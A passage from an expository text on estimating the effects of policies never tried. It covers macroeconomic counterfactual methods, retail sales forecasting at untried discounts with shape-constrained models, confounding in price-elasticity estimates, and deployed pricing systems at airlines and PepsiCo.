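Large models remain the usual tool for estimating what a different policy would have done. Furman, in *What If?*, uses the Federal Reserve's model, FRB/US, to simulate alternative histories such as a smaller stimulus in 2021 or no tariff increases in 2025 and 2026. He warns against treating the results as the truth. Inflation in the model barely responds to economic activity, so the model missed the inflation of 2021 and 2022 and may also understate how much a different policy would have changed it. The model's parameters also come largely from calm periods.

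Some recent research tries to answer such questions with fewer assumptions about how people decide. Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf, in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023), start from the effects of past policy surprises, which economists can estimate from data. Suppose an oil shock raised inflation by 3 points while the central bank raised its interest rate by 1 point, and past surprises suggest that each unexpected point on the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point. An economist wants to know what would have happened if the bank had raised the rate by as many points as inflation rose. Adding a surprise of s points makes the rise in the rate 1 + s and the rise in inflation 3 − 0.5s. These are equal when s is about 1.33, so both would have risen by about 2.33 points.

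A lasting change of rule also changes the interest rates that people expect in later quarters. The full method therefore requires the measured effects of news about the rate one quarter ahead, two quarters ahead and so on, and combines them so that the new rule holds in every quarter. McKay and Wolf prove that the answer is then correct for a broad family of linear models and is not subject to the Lucas critique, because people in these models respond to the path of interest rates they expect and not to the rule behind it. The measured effects already include that response. The economist need not know whether expectations are rational or how firms set prices.

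*A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy* (Régis Barnichon and Geert Mesters, 2023) uses similar evidence to check a central bank's planned decision. The method needs only a forecast under the planned policy and the measured effects of a policy surprise. If the bank expects inflation one point above target and unemployment on target, and a surprise one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points and raises unemployment by 0.2, the bank can improve on its plan. With equal weights on the squared misses on inflation and unemployment, it should set the rate about 1.7 points higher than planned.

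These methods replace a full model with narrower assumptions, which can also be false. If people treat a rate rise as a sign of what the central bank knows about the economy, they will interpret the same rise differently under a different rule, and the old measurements will no longer apply. Economists have also measured only a few kinds of surprise, mostly small ones about the near future, so in practice they must either approximate a new rule or fill the gaps with a structural model. An increase of 1.7 points is many times larger than the typical surprise they used to estimate the effects. The calculation assumes that effects grow in proportion to the size of the surprise, an assumption Sims warned about in 1974.

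## Forecasting sales at prices no shop has charged

A retailer considering a 60% price cut faces much the same problem as a central bank planning an unusually large rate rise. Neither has records of a change that large, so somebody has to assume how the response continues beyond the data. Retail data are far more plentiful than national statistics, but a shop that has never cut a price by more than 40% has no sales at 60% off to learn from. Karthik Iyer's *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen*, from November 2026, gets round this with artificial shops. Iyer wrote the formula that generates their sales, so it gives the correct sales at any price, including prices the shops never charged.

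### Artificial shops with known answers

Each artificial world has 18 stores that sell 20 products for 260 weeks. Expected sales depend on the product, the season, a slowly drifting level of demand and the merchant's plan, which covers the regular price, temporary cuts, promotions and displays. Actual sales vary randomly around the expected figure. The merchants cut prices by 10% to 40%. In some worlds they time the cuts at random, and in others they favour weeks when demand is already high.

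The worlds come in three shapes, which differ mainly in how a temporary price cut affects sales. In the log-linear world, a cut of fraction c multiplies sales by 1/(1 − c)^2.5, a constant-elasticity curve. In the bent world, the multiplier is 1 + 1.015(1 − e^(−c/0.15)), which rises quickly and then flattens near 2. In the kinked world, cuts of up to 10% have no effect, then sales rise in a straight line to 1.6 times normal at a 40% cut and stay there for deeper cuts. The table gives sales as a multiple of normal.

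| Temporary cut | Log-linear world | Bent world | Kinked world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.30 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.05 | 1.82 | 1.30 |
| 40% | 3.59 | 1.94 | 1.60 |
| 60% | 9.88 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

Real sales give some support to the bent and kinked shapes. *Semiparametric Analysis to Estimate the Deal Effect Curve* (van Heerde, Leeflang and Wittink, 1999) fitted flexible curves to supermarket records from the United States and the Netherlands. Most of the curves were flat for small discounts, steep in the middle and flat again for large ones. Sales of canned tuna hardly moved until the discount reached about 10%, and one brand's response levelled off at about 40%, much as in the kinked world. For the other two brands the levelling-off was uncertain. Standard curves with a fixed form often overstated the effect of the largest discounts. In later weeks with a discount on the tuna, the flexible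 model's mean squared error was 52% lower than that of a constant-elasticity model. The research company AC Nielsen had used that model and its variants in more than 2,000 commercial projects.

Iyer fitted 2,853 models of three kinds, at a computing cost of about $135. The first kind, LightGBM, is a widely used program that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the ones before it. The second is a log-linear regression whose price response has the constant-elasticity form. The third is a world model, a neural network that Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, had built for ordinary sales forecasting. One part of the network turns a product's recent sales and prices into a list of numbers called its state, and another part updates the state each week under the planned prices and promotions. The forecast is a baseline for a week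 with nothing planned, multiplied by a lift that equals one when the plan is empty. On public retail data, Iyer and Dabbeeru found that the world model and LightGBM were close in overall accuracy, but LightGBM was clearly better in price-cut weeks in all six product categories from Dominick's, a Chicago chain. A retailer judging by past forecasts would therefore probably choose LightGBM to plan its discounts.

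In the artificial shops, the models learned from the first 252 weeks and then forecast the last eight, under the merchants' own plan and under eight plans that no merchant had followed. Two of these eight deepened every planned price cut, one to 50% and the other to 60%. Four raised or lowered the regular price by 5% or 10% for all eight weeks. Of the remaining two, one moved promotions and displays to each product's quietest weeks, and the other cancelled them all.

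The error measure compares predicted and true changes in sales rather than sales levels. For each new plan, Iyer divided the predicted change from the merchants' own plan by the true change and took the absolute value of the ratio's natural logarithm. A correct prediction scores 0, and a prediction of half or twice the true change scores 0.69. The score is capped at 3.0, a twentyfold miss, and a prediction in the wrong direction also scores 3.0. Iyer then averaged the scores over the eight plans, so changes in the regular price carry half the weight in the final figure and deep cuts only a quarter.

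### What the models predict beyond a 40% cut

LightGBM predicted a tenth of the true gain from a 60% cut. For every price beyond the data, its trees repeat the last value they learned, as the tree in the first section did. Suppose a merchant in the log-linear world deepens a planned 25% cut to 60%. The true multiplier rises from 2.05 to 9.88. A tree cannot predict much more than 3.59, the multiplier at the deepest cut in the data, so even a perfectly fitted tree would predict only a fifth of the gain from the deeper cut. In practice, the tree's last price interval also contains shallower cuts, and averaging them in lowers the prediction further.

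Islam and Mohammed (2026) measured such ceilings in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*. They trained boosted trees on individual sales series, then used them to forecast the total across all series, which was far larger than any value in the training data. On M5, a public record of Walmart sales, the forecast was too low by a factor of up to 496. A single tree cannot predict more than the largest value it was fitted to. A sum of trees has no exact limit of this kind, but in an experiment with 48 fitted models the highest prediction was 95% of the largest training value. Fitting straight lines within the intervals reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

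The log-linear model has the opposite fault. In the bent world it predicted 16.8 times the true gain from a 60% cut. A constant-elasticity curve that roughly fits the bent shape for cuts between 10% and 40% has an elasticity of about −1.6. Deepening a 25% cut to 60% raises that curve's multiplier from 1.58 to 4.33, while the true one rises from 1.82 to 2.00, so the predicted gain is about sixteen times the true gain. The ratio is so large partly because the true gain is tiny, since customers in this world have almost finished responding by a 25% discount.

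The two errors are similar on Iyer's measure, at 2.3 for the trees and 2.8 for the curve, but they would lead a shop searching for the best discount to very different choices. In the bent world, going from 40% off to 60% off cuts revenue by about 32%, because the price falls by a third and sales barely move. The fitted curve predicts a 28% rise in revenue, so the search would choose the deeper discount. The trees predict no extra sales, so the search would stay at 40%. A flat forecast is safe only for price cuts. For a price rise, it led the shop in the first section to a price of 20.

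According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), neural networks can fail in either way, because their predictions may level off at a constant or continue in a straight line beyond the range of their training data.

All three kinds of model overestimated the gain from even small changes in the regular price. In the log-linear world, lowering the regular price by 10% raises sales by about 5%, because customers respond to a lasting price with an elasticity of only −0.5. A temporary cut of 10% raises sales by 30%. The models used the highest price of the past 12 weeks as the regular price, so they could not distinguish a new lasting price from a temporary cut. The world model predicted 6.4 times the true gain, the log-linear model 6.1 times and LightGBM 3.9 times.

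Iyer then used each model to pick the regular price with the highest predicted revenue from five options, ranging from a 10% cut to a 10% increase. With an elasticity of −0.5, revenue grows with the square root of the price, so the 10% increase is the best option and the 10% cut is the worst, earning 9.5% less. The prices picked using the world model and the log-linear model both earned 9.5% less than the best option, which means they were typically the worst of the five.

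### Good forecasters that simulate badly

Forecast accuracy helped somewhat in choosing between kinds of model. In each world, Iyer compared 25 versions (twelve world models, twelve LightGBM models and one log-linear model). The rank correlation between a version's forecast error on the merchants' own plans and its error on the new plans was between 0.32 and 0.66. A retailer who picked the best forecaster would therefore tend to get a better simulator too.

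Among the twelve versions of the world model alone, this advice could backfire. When merchants placed their cuts at random, the correlation was 0.64 in the log-linear world and 0.43 in the bent world. When they favoured busy weeks, it mostly turned negative, with a low of −0.69 (interval −0.79 to −0.37) in the bent world. A planned cut is then a sign of strong demand, so a version that attributes more sales to cuts forecasts better but simulates worse. However, the correlation did not fall steadily as the preference for busy weeks grew. At the strongest preference, it was only −0.05 in the bent world. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from twelve versions and three random repeats of each setting.

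For the LightGBM versions, the correlation stayed positive on the new plans, between 0.23 and 0.62. But the versions that forecast better led to worse choices of regular price in all eight settings.

*Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (Schultz, Stephan and colleagues, 2023), a study at the fashion retailer Zalando, found a similar reversal. It simulated about 4,500 products and tested several neural networks under the usual pricing policy and under discounts that departed from it. A standard network had a mean absolute error of 11.5 under the usual policy and 16.3 under the changed one. A stripped-down version of the paper's own method was slightly better under the usual policy, at 11.0, but much worse under the changed one, at 20.5. The full method had the lowest error in both tests. On Zalando's real sales, it was slightly less accurate than the best alternative under the usual policy and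 the most accurate when the policy changed.

These results call into question an assumption that practitioners often make, that better demand forecasts lead to more reliable elasticities. *Monodense Deep Neural Model for Determining Item Price Elasticity* (2026), by Garg, Yaswanth and colleagues at Walmart, makes this argument and therefore ranks its three models by forecast error. It also compares the models with known elasticities for a sample of products, which is the more relevant test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls checks of this general kind stress tests. An analyst states how a model should behave, then examines its output on inputs designed to reveal whether it does, such as Iyer's eight plans, which test price response.

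### The price rules

Iyer first tried four training methods meant to help the world model learn the effects of actions. They changed its error little, from 1.06 to between 1.05 and 1.06 in the log-linear world, and from 1.39 to between 1.34 and 1.39 in the bent world. No training method could make up for the missing data, because the merchants' history contained no price cut deeper than 40%.

What worked was a set of structural constraints on the price response, written as one equation:

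log m = a₁(1 − e^(−c/b)) − a₂ log(1 − c) − γ log(r/u)

Here m is the factor by which prices multiply sales, c the depth of the temporary cut, r the regular price as the retailer records it, and u the product's usual price. The network learns a₁, a₂, b and γ for each product and store, and all four must be positive, so predicted sales cannot fall as a cut deepens. Flexible models break this rule in practice. In *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, Iyer (2026) deepened the planned cuts step by step in fully tuned world models of Dominick's sales, and between 29% and 83% of the steps lowered the forecast.

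The first term is a gain that rises towards a₁ and levels off sooner when b is small. With a₁ = 0.7 and b = 0.13, this term alone comes within 3% of the bent world's true multiplier at every cut in the table above.

The second term is a gain that grows without limit as the cut deepens. With a₂ = 2.5 and no first term, it reproduces the log-linear world exactly. Iyer caps it only by treating any cut deeper than 95% as a cut of 95%, where a₂ = 2.5 would multiply sales by nearly 1,800. Whenever a₂ is above 1, revenue eventually rises as the cut approaches 100%. The rules therefore fix the direction of the response but do not stop a search for the highest revenue from ending at an extreme discount.

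The third term gives lasting prices their own elasticity, γ. Randomised experiments at Dominick's, cited in Iyer's audit, support this separation. The chain raised or lowered regular prices by 10%, and sales volume changed by about 3% over 16 weeks. That is an elasticity near −0.3, much weaker than the usual response to a temporary cut.

The rest of the network receives neither price, so it cannot learn a price effect that contradicts the equation. Kasahara and colleagues did the same in some of their shipping models, which used machine learning to correct an engineering formula. They did not give the learned part speed or anything calculated from it, so the correction could change a ship's overall predicted fuel use without altering how the formula responds to speed.

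### The same rules in simpler models

The table shows the median error on the new plans in each shape of world. All the models with rules also receive the recorded regular price.

| Model | Log-linear world | Bent world | Kinked world |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.06 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| World model with rules | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| LightGBM | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| LightGBM with rules | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
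| Log-linear model | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| Log-linear model with rules | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

In the bent world, the rules reduced the world model's typical error from a factor of about 4 to about 1.3. Its accuracy on the merchants' own plans stayed about the same, and the revenue lost to a badly chosen regular price fell from 9.6% to 0.4%.

Part of the improvement came from the recorded regular price. Adding it to the log-linear model, with no other change, lowered that model's error in the log-linear world from 0.82 to 0.17. The world model needed the rules to use this information. With the regular price alone, its error in the bent world rose from 1.39 to 2.14, because it predicted that a lasting price change would have almost no effect. It still chose the right regular price, since raising the price is the best option if customers hardly react. A test of this decision alone would therefore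 not have revealed that the model was badly wrong about demand.

The simple regression with the rules beat the world model with the rules in both the log-linear and the bent worlds, so a neural network is unnecessary where the regression equation can represent the true curve. LightGBM gained less from the rules because its version only stops predicted sales from rising with price, which does not help a tree predict beyond the regular prices in its data. At a regular price 10% lower, LightGBM still predicted 3.5 times the true change in the bent world.

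Iyer added the kinked world after a reviewer objected that the rules might have improved the forecasts only because they suited the other worlds. The equation cannot represent a response in which discounts have no effect up to 10% and no further effect beyond 40%. In 36 of 40 kinked worlds, the world model with the rules had a lower error than the log-linear model with the rules. The log-linear model overstated the gain from a 60% cut by a factor of 3.4, and the world model by a factor of 1.6. Iyer credits the network's freedom to learn whatever the rules leave open. That explanation is incomplete, because price reaches the network only through the equation. Nor does the advantage come from the week-to-week state updates that make this network a world model, since removing them made almost no difference.

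### Where the rules mislead

In the log-linear world, the world model with the rules predicted only half of the true gain from a 60% cut because it had learned too small a value of a₂. The model could represent the true curve, but the data did not clearly identify it. For example, a₁ = 1.25, b = 0.5 and a₂ = 1 give sales within about 8% of the truth for every cut from 10% to 40%, a difference that noise in the sales record could easily hide. At 60%, these values give a multiplier of 6.0 when the truth is 9.9, and for a merchant who deepens a cut from 25% to 60% they predict about half of the real gain. This is a mild form of assumption-driven bias. The flattening term, which saved the forecast in the bent world, made it possible here to fit the data plausibly while underestimating the effect of deep cuts.

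More sales at familiar discounts would only slowly narrow the choice of processes that could have produced them. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states the general result that infinitely many processes agree as closely as one likes inside a finite range of data but differ without limit outside it.

Random trials had little effect for the same reason. Iyer generated further worlds in which 5% of the training records carried a random price cut of 10% to 40%, along with random promotions and displays. In the bent world, the trials lowered the error of the world model with the rules by 0.04, to 0.23, and that of the log-linear model with the rules by 0.03, to 0.14. The error of plain LightGBM fell by 0.07, to 0.82, and that of the plain world model fell by 0.02, to 1.37. Random timing breaks the link between discounts and busy weeks, so a model can measure the effect of a 30% cut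 with less bias, but the trials still include no sales at 60% off.

Iyer had planned trials with price cuts of up to 60%, but cancelled them before reading any results because the models would then no longer have been predicting untried discounts. That was right for the experiment, but for a retailer, the obvious way to find out how a deep cut affects sales would be to try it in a few stores.

The rules may also be wrong about the direction of the response. Iyer points out that shoppers may take a very deep discount as a sign of poor quality, and that a popular offer can empty the shelves. Sales would then fall as the discount deepened, but the equation rules this out whatever the data show. *Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials* (Heredia and Roncel, 2026) uses a softer rule for supermarket beer. The model is penalised during fitting when predicted demand rises with a product's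 own price, but it can still predict such a rise if the data support it strongly enough. Beyond the range of past prices, there are no data to justify an exception, and the penalty cannot guarantee a sensible response.

Iyer also tried the approach on artificial medical records in which doctors give sicker patients larger doses. Without rules, every model predicted that a higher dose would make patients worse. With the rules, the world model got the direction of the effect right but not its size. The drug's effect in these records depends on the amount built up over several days, and the rules described only the dose given that day. Supplying the accumulated level reduced the world model's error from 2.86 to 1.91. Where doses followed severity, it still predicted only 0.12 to 0.32 of the true gain from a dose of 60% of the maximum.

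### Deep cuts in real shops

With real sales records, the closest substitute for testing a model on an untried plan is to train it without the rarest plans that merchants did run, then test it on those. Iyer did this with two public data sets, removing every price cut deeper than 30% from the training data and then forecasting weeks with such cuts. Breakfast at the Frat covers 55 products in 77 stores, and The Complete Journey records the purchases of 2,500 households. The cleanest test uses weeks with a deep price cut but no advertising or display. The errors below are total absolute forecast errors divided by total sales, so they can't be compared with the scores from the artificial shops.

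| Model | Breakfast at the Frat | The Complete Journey |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| World model with rules | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| LightGBM | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| LightGBM with rules | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Log-linear model | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Log-linear model with rules | 1.26 | 0.45 |

On Breakfast at the Frat, the rules improved the world model at all eight starting dates, but plain LightGBM was still slightly better. On The Complete Journey, the world model with the rules had the lowest error, although its improvement over the plain world model was small and could be due to chance. The log-linear model with the rules was the best simulator in two of the three artificial worlds, but it was the least reliable on the deepest price cuts in Breakfast at the Frat. It had been fitted to discounts of up to 30%, and it predicted that sales would keep rising at deeper discounts when in fact they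 stopped rising.

When Iyer included deep cuts that came with advertising or a display, the rules raised the world model's error at the Frat stores from 0.39 to 0.43. The rules also didn't help with lasting changes in the regular price, although these had been among their clearest successes in the artificial shops. Such changes are rare in public data. The Frat stores recorded their regular prices loosely, and for a third data set, M5, Iyer had to infer them from the prices charged. Poor records may therefore explain the failure as much as a poor rule does, but the real data provide no evidence for the part of the equation that covers regular prices.

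Most of the evidence for the rules thus comes from worlds that one researcher designed. Iyer fixed the original plan before running anything, wrote down each addition before its runs and published the code, which makes selective reporting less likely. But Iyer added the rules and the bent world after the first results, and the 40 kinked worlds share the same curve, so 36 wins out of 40 show consistency within a single design. The networks were also small and trained for at most 2,000 steps, compared with 3,000 to 30,000 for Iyer and Dabbeeru's tuned versions, so the plain world model's errors may overstate those of a larger one.

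The new plans were also a fixed list, and each changed one variable at a time. The study searched over a model's forecasts only to choose among five regular prices and to select weeks to promote. A pricing optimiser can combine cuts, promotions and regular prices across thousands of products. The average error over eight plans chosen in advance is weak evidence of how far a model would overrate the combination that such a search picked.

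## Price-setting systems trained on past prices

Deep discounts mislead a model because no shop has tried them. A model can also be wrong about prices that a shop has charged many times, if the people who set those prices were responding to demand. Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, describe this kind of confounding with two equations. Let q be weekly sales, p the price, and ξ (xi) the demand that the retailer anticipates but does not record, such as the effect of a local event. Leaving out constants,

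log q = β log p + ξ + ε

log p = −δξ + ν

Here β is the true elasticity, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. The number δ measures how far the retailer cuts the price when it expects strong demand, ν covers every other reason for a price change, and ε is noise. A regression of log sales on log price divides their covariance by the variance of log price. Hidden demand contributes −δ·Var(ξ) to that covariance, so with plenty of data the fitted slope is

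β − δ·Var(ξ)/Var(log p)

Low prices coincide with busy weeks, and the regression credits the price with the extra sales.

Suppose the true elasticity is −2, δ is 0.25 and ξ has a standard deviation of 0.4, so its variance is 0.16. The retailer's response to ξ adds 0.25² × 0.16 = 0.01 to the variance of log price. If other price changes add 0.03, the total is 0.04, and the fitted slope is −2 − 0.25 × 0.16/0.04 = −3.

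When demand has a constant elasticity of −e, with e above 1, the most profitable price is e/(e − 1) times the unit cost. Suppose the unit cost is 4 and the true elasticity is −2, but the model's fitted elasticity is −3. The most profitable price is 8, but an optimiser using the fitted elasticity picks 6. Suppose also that the shop normally charges 8 and sells 100 units a week, for a profit of 400. The model predicts that at a price of 6 the shop will sell 237 units and earn 474, a gain of about 19%. The shop actually sells 178 units and earns 356, which is 11% less than it earned at 8.

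This mistake involves no extrapolation. If log prices are normally distributed, the shop charged 6 or less in about one week in 13, so a trust region around past prices could easily include the bad price. More weeks of data from the same pricing policy would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong slope.

The bias reverses if managers raise prices when they expect a rush, as the shop in the first section did before holidays. When δ is −0.25, the fitted slope is −1. Predicted profit then rises with every increase in price, so the search finds no best price. If other price changes add only 0.005 to the variance, the slope is +0.67, and the model predicts that raising the price makes customers buy more.

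A better search algorithm does not solve these problems. *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (Mišić, 2017) shows how to find the provably best inputs for a model made of many decision trees, and applies the method to supermarket prices. The paper warns that the model's prediction at a chosen price may differ from the effect of charging that price, but sets the problem aside by assuming the model is "beyond suspicion".

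### Better forecasts without better price effects

Hong and colleagues measured the damage with simulated sales of 40 facial-tissue products in 731 stores, modelled on real store records. They generated two versions of each data set from the same random draws, one in which discounts deepen when hidden demand is high and one in which they don't. Each model then predicted how sales would change if the price of a promoted product or brand rose or fell by 10%.

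The models included LightGBM, the tree program that Iyer also tested, and several foundation models, which are networks already trained on many data sets that forecast a new series from examples without further fitting. Hong and colleagues increased the number of examples from 100 store-weeks to as many as 102,340, depending on what each model could accept. Forecasts generally improved, but in the confounded data the error in the predicted effect of price stayed flat or grew for every model except the econometric method described below. Without confounding, more data generally reduced both this error and the forecast error.

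CCPFN, a foundation model built to estimate causal effects, did no better than the forecasting models. It was pretrained on the assumption that its inputs include every common cause of price and sales, which is false for store records.

Confounding affected the models differently. LightGBM's error in the price effect was 9.2% of sales with confounding and 6.6% without, but three of the foundation models had slightly lower errors with confounding. This may be because these models underestimate the response to price, and confounding pushes their estimates back up.

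Hong and colleagues also used real records of crackers and cereals from the Chicago chain Dominick's, but there they could check only whether each model predicted lower sales after a 10% price increase.

| Model | Crackers: forecast error | Crackers: right direction | Cereals: forecast error | Cereals: right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.368 | 83.4% | 0.499 | 94.2% |
| TabPFN | 0.383 | 84.4% | 0.380 | 78.8% |
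| TabICLv2 | 0.437 | 85.2% | 0.413 | 89.2% |
| TabFM | 0.484 | 84.4% | 0.494 | 86.9% |
| LightGBM | 0.389 | 91.5% | 0.367 | 83.8% |
| Double machine learning | 0.463 | 100% | 0.442 | 100% |

In each category, the best forecaster predicted unchanged or higher sales in about one in six cases. Double machine learning, an econometric method, forecast less accurately in seven of the ten comparisons but always predicted lower sales.

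The formula above doesn't explain the wrong directions, because discounting in busy weeks makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. The cause could be too few price changes in the records, or managers raising prices when demand was strong. Double machine learning's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the method estimated one discount effect for a whole category, and getting that one sign right made nearly every case correct. The simulation is stronger evidence for the method. With confounding, its error was 4.6%, and even the true demand curve would have an error of 4.2% because of the way the simulation rounds prices.

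The method works because it uses an instrument, something that changes the price, is unrelated to hidden demand, and affects sales only through the price. Supplier costs are a common example. If a cost increase raises the price by 5% and sales fall by 10%, the elasticity is −2, whatever the retailer expected that week. Double machine learning first removes the influence of recorded factors, such as the store and the week, from sales, prices and costs. It then measures how sales respond to the remaining price changes caused by costs.

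Simply adding costs to a forecasting model as another input makes the problem worse. In the shop example, suppose costs account for 0.02 of the variance in log price. Once the model includes cost, the remaining variance is 0.02, half of it caused by hidden demand, and the slope becomes −2 − 0.04/0.02 = −4. In the simulation, when Hong and colleagues gave LightGBM the raw instruments, its forecasts improved, but its error in the price effect rose from 9.2% to 15.3%, worse than the 14.4% error from predicting no response at all. They reduced the error to 6.4% by supplying the part of the price that the instruments did not explain. That part includes the effect of hidden demand, so the model can attribute the extra sales to it instead of to the price.

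### Constraints on the response to price

Companies also use outside knowledge of how customers behave. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from IBM Research that prices seat upgrades for a large airline. Airlines often charge more when they expect strong demand, so an ordinary model may predict that higher prices attract buyers.

The system learned from about 43 million transactions to estimate the chance that a customer would buy an upgrade at each of 10 to 25 prices. To reduce the bias, it gives extra weight to the outcomes of prices that were unusual for the kind of booking. This weighting assumes the records contain everything that influenced both price and demand, so it cannot correct for a hidden ξ.

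In markets with little past price variation, some of the estimated curves still sloped upwards. Drissi and colleagues adjusted each curve until its elasticity fell within a plausible range supplied by analysts, and kept it anchored at the price the customer had seen. The optimiser then chose up to 50 pricing rules per market. It had to keep predicted upgrade sales close to past levels and limit how often prices rose or fell compared with the past.

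The airline tried the system in 12 markets for 17 weeks in 2023. Some of the prices had never been charged before, so the weighting would have required dividing by zero. For these prices the system used only the fitted model, and Drissi and colleagues acknowledge that its extrapolation carries no guarantee. They compared the 12 markets with weighted combinations of 30 others, chosen to match revenue in the nine weeks before the trial. Upgrade revenue per booking was 6.9% higher than in the comparison. They report gains of 0.5% in the first six weeks and 8.9% in the next eleven, but the average of these gains, weighted by number of weeks, is 5.9% rather than 6.9%.

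This result was measured in actual revenue, so it holds even if the demand model is wrong. But the system replaced fixed prices that staff had set by hand, and it introduced the model, the elasticity correction and the other limits at the same time. The trial therefore cannot show how much the correction contributed, or whether any reasonable variation in price would have earned much of the gain.

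PepsiCo has even less price variation to learn from, because it changes most regular prices only once or twice a year. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (Llenas, Salazar-Treviño and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that calculates each elasticity by adding parts for the category, brand, pack size, flavour and retailer. For example, the parts might be −1.5 for the category, +0.2 for the brand, −0.3 for a large pack, 0 for the flavour and −0.1 for the retailer, which gives an elasticity of −1.7 even if that product's own price has never changed. The model thus assumes that a large pack changes price sensitivity by the same amount for every brand.

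PepsiCo bases the model's starting assumptions on surveys in which shoppers choose between hypothetical products, where it has them. A penalty strongly discourages positive elasticities. Staff then check that the estimates for each brand and size lie between −2.5 and 0, and compare them with managers' expectations. Since the penalty has already pushed the estimates below zero, their negative sign is not evidence that sales in the data fell as prices rose.

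The range also restricts the search only loosely. In the single-product formula above, an elasticity of −2.5 gives a price of 1.67 times cost, and at −1 or closer to zero there is no best price. PepsiCo's optimiser therefore needs its other limits, which cover margins, sales volume, market share and the relation between prices of different pack sizes. It also uses only the average estimate of each elasticity, so it treats well-measured and barely measured products alike.

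Llenas and colleagues report that senior management confirmed improvements in revenue and margin, but the figures are confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well the system works as a whole, or how much the penalty or the range contributed.

### Limits on the prices themselves

A modeller can limit prices without assuming anything about how customers respond. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing*, worked with a low-cost airline that charges passengers for choosing a seat in advance. Their software had to keep each fee between about 95% and 115% of its existing level.

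The system sorts passengers into at most eight groups with simple questions, such as how many days remain before departure. Within each group, a choice model gives every type of seat a score and predicts that passengers choose higher-scoring options more often. A shape constraint requires the score to fall as the seat's price rises. The training data came from an earlier experiment that set prices at random, so hidden demand had not influenced those prices.

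The airline tested the system for 23 weeks in 48 markets, choosing at random between the new and old prices each time a customer logged in. Zhang and colleagues assigned each booking to the first set of prices they observed for it. Seat revenue per passenger was 1.170 Singapore dollars under the new prices and 1.051 under the old, a gain of 11.3% with a 95% interval from 1.2% to 22.9%. The number of premium seats bought per passenger rose by 24.5%. This is stronger evidence than the upgrade trial because the prices were assigned at random, although a customer who logged in again could see the other set.

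Zhang and colleagues point out that the test measured the policy as a whole. No group of passengers was offered prices from the same demand model with wider limits, so the narrow band may have prevented losses or a larger gain. In separate simulations, they let prices range from zero to twice their base level. The policy lost between about 3% and 5% of the attainable revenue, even though the simulated customers followed the same kind of model.

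Ikeda, Nishimura and Umetani (2024), in *Interpretable Price Bounds Estimation with Shape Constraints in Price Optimization*, estimated price limits from records of how staff at Recruit, a Japanese company, had adjusted profit margins. For each current margin, their method finds the range in which staff usually set the next one. It then smooths the limits so that both rise with the current margin, the lower limit at an increasing rate and the upper limit at a decreasing rate.

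They tested the limits on held-back pricing decisions, with and without the smoothing. The smoothing reduced the average error by about 10% for two simple methods, but by only 0.1% for the most accurate method, a classifier that flags unusual decisions. Recruit adopted one of the simpler methods because its limits matched the staff's intuition better.

The comparison isolates a constraint's effect only on how well the limits match what staff do. If staff have always priced a product too low, limits that match their practice will keep the price too low. Ikeda and colleagues report that revenue and profit rose after Recruit adopted the method, but give no figures.

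### When the range decides the price

When software moves any elasticity estimate outside a plausible range to the nearest limit, the analyst's choice of limits can set the price, with the data determining only which limit applies. Suppose an analyst allows elasticities from −3.5 to −1.5 for the shop whose fitted slope was +0.67 when the true elasticity was −2. The software uses −1.5 and charges 12, which earns 356 instead of the 400 available at a price of 8. If the analyst had put the weaker limit at −2.5, the price would have been about 6.70.

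The same range doesn't protect the shop that discounts in busy weeks, because its fitted slope of −3 is within the range. The software accepts the slope and sets the price at 6. Analysts can catch a curve that slopes the wrong way, but confounding often produces a plausible estimate. Their sense of what is plausible may also come from earlier estimates with the same bias. PepsiCo uses each round's elasticities as starting assumptions for the next, which keeps its prices stable but could also preserve an early mistake.

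Even a price range that determines the answer may be better than none. Without it, the price would rise to the software's maximum because the curve slopes upward. If that maximum were 40, the shop would earn 144, far less than the 356 it earns at 12.

A company can find out how much the recommended price depends on the range by running the search at both limits. In the example the prices would be 5.60 and 12, so the analyst's judgement affects the price far more than the sales records do. PepsiCo similarly varies its demand estimates moderately to see whether the recommended prices are stable.

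### What price experiments can settle

Random prices remove confounding. If the shop tosses a coin each week to choose between 7 and 9, the price no longer depends on expected demand, so δ is zero and the fitted slope is the true elasticity, apart from sampling error. Hidden demand still makes sales vary, so after a year in one store the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.9, barely precise enough to distinguish an elasticity of −2 from −3. With 1,000 independent store-weeks, it would be about ±0.2.

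An experiment with prices of 7 and 9 gives little information about a price of 14, and Iyer's random trials had the same limitation. A short test also cannot show how rivals will eventually respond, or whether customers who stocked up at the low price will buy less later.

Some companies cannot run such a test, or choose not to. The airline that sold upgrades decided against random prices because charging similar customers different amounts raised legal and ethical concerns. Its system still tried new prices over the weeks, and Drissi and colleagues credit these with much of the later improvement. But the software chose them using its own predictions, so a new price could coincide with other changes in the same week.

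To measure what a constraint contributes, a company has to vary it. The low-cost airline could add a third group of passengers, whose fees would be set using the same demand model but limited to between 80% and 130% of the old fees. Comparing that group's revenue with the revenue from the narrow-band group would show whether the tighter limits helped.

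## Investment portfolios built on estimated returns

Past returns show what any mix of the recorded shares would have earned a small investor, whose purchases hardly move share prices. Economists can therefore try many constraints on the same data and compare the results, whereas an airline has to run an experiment to learn what a different fee would have earned. Optimisers still fail badly here, but untried prices and confounding explain little of the failure.

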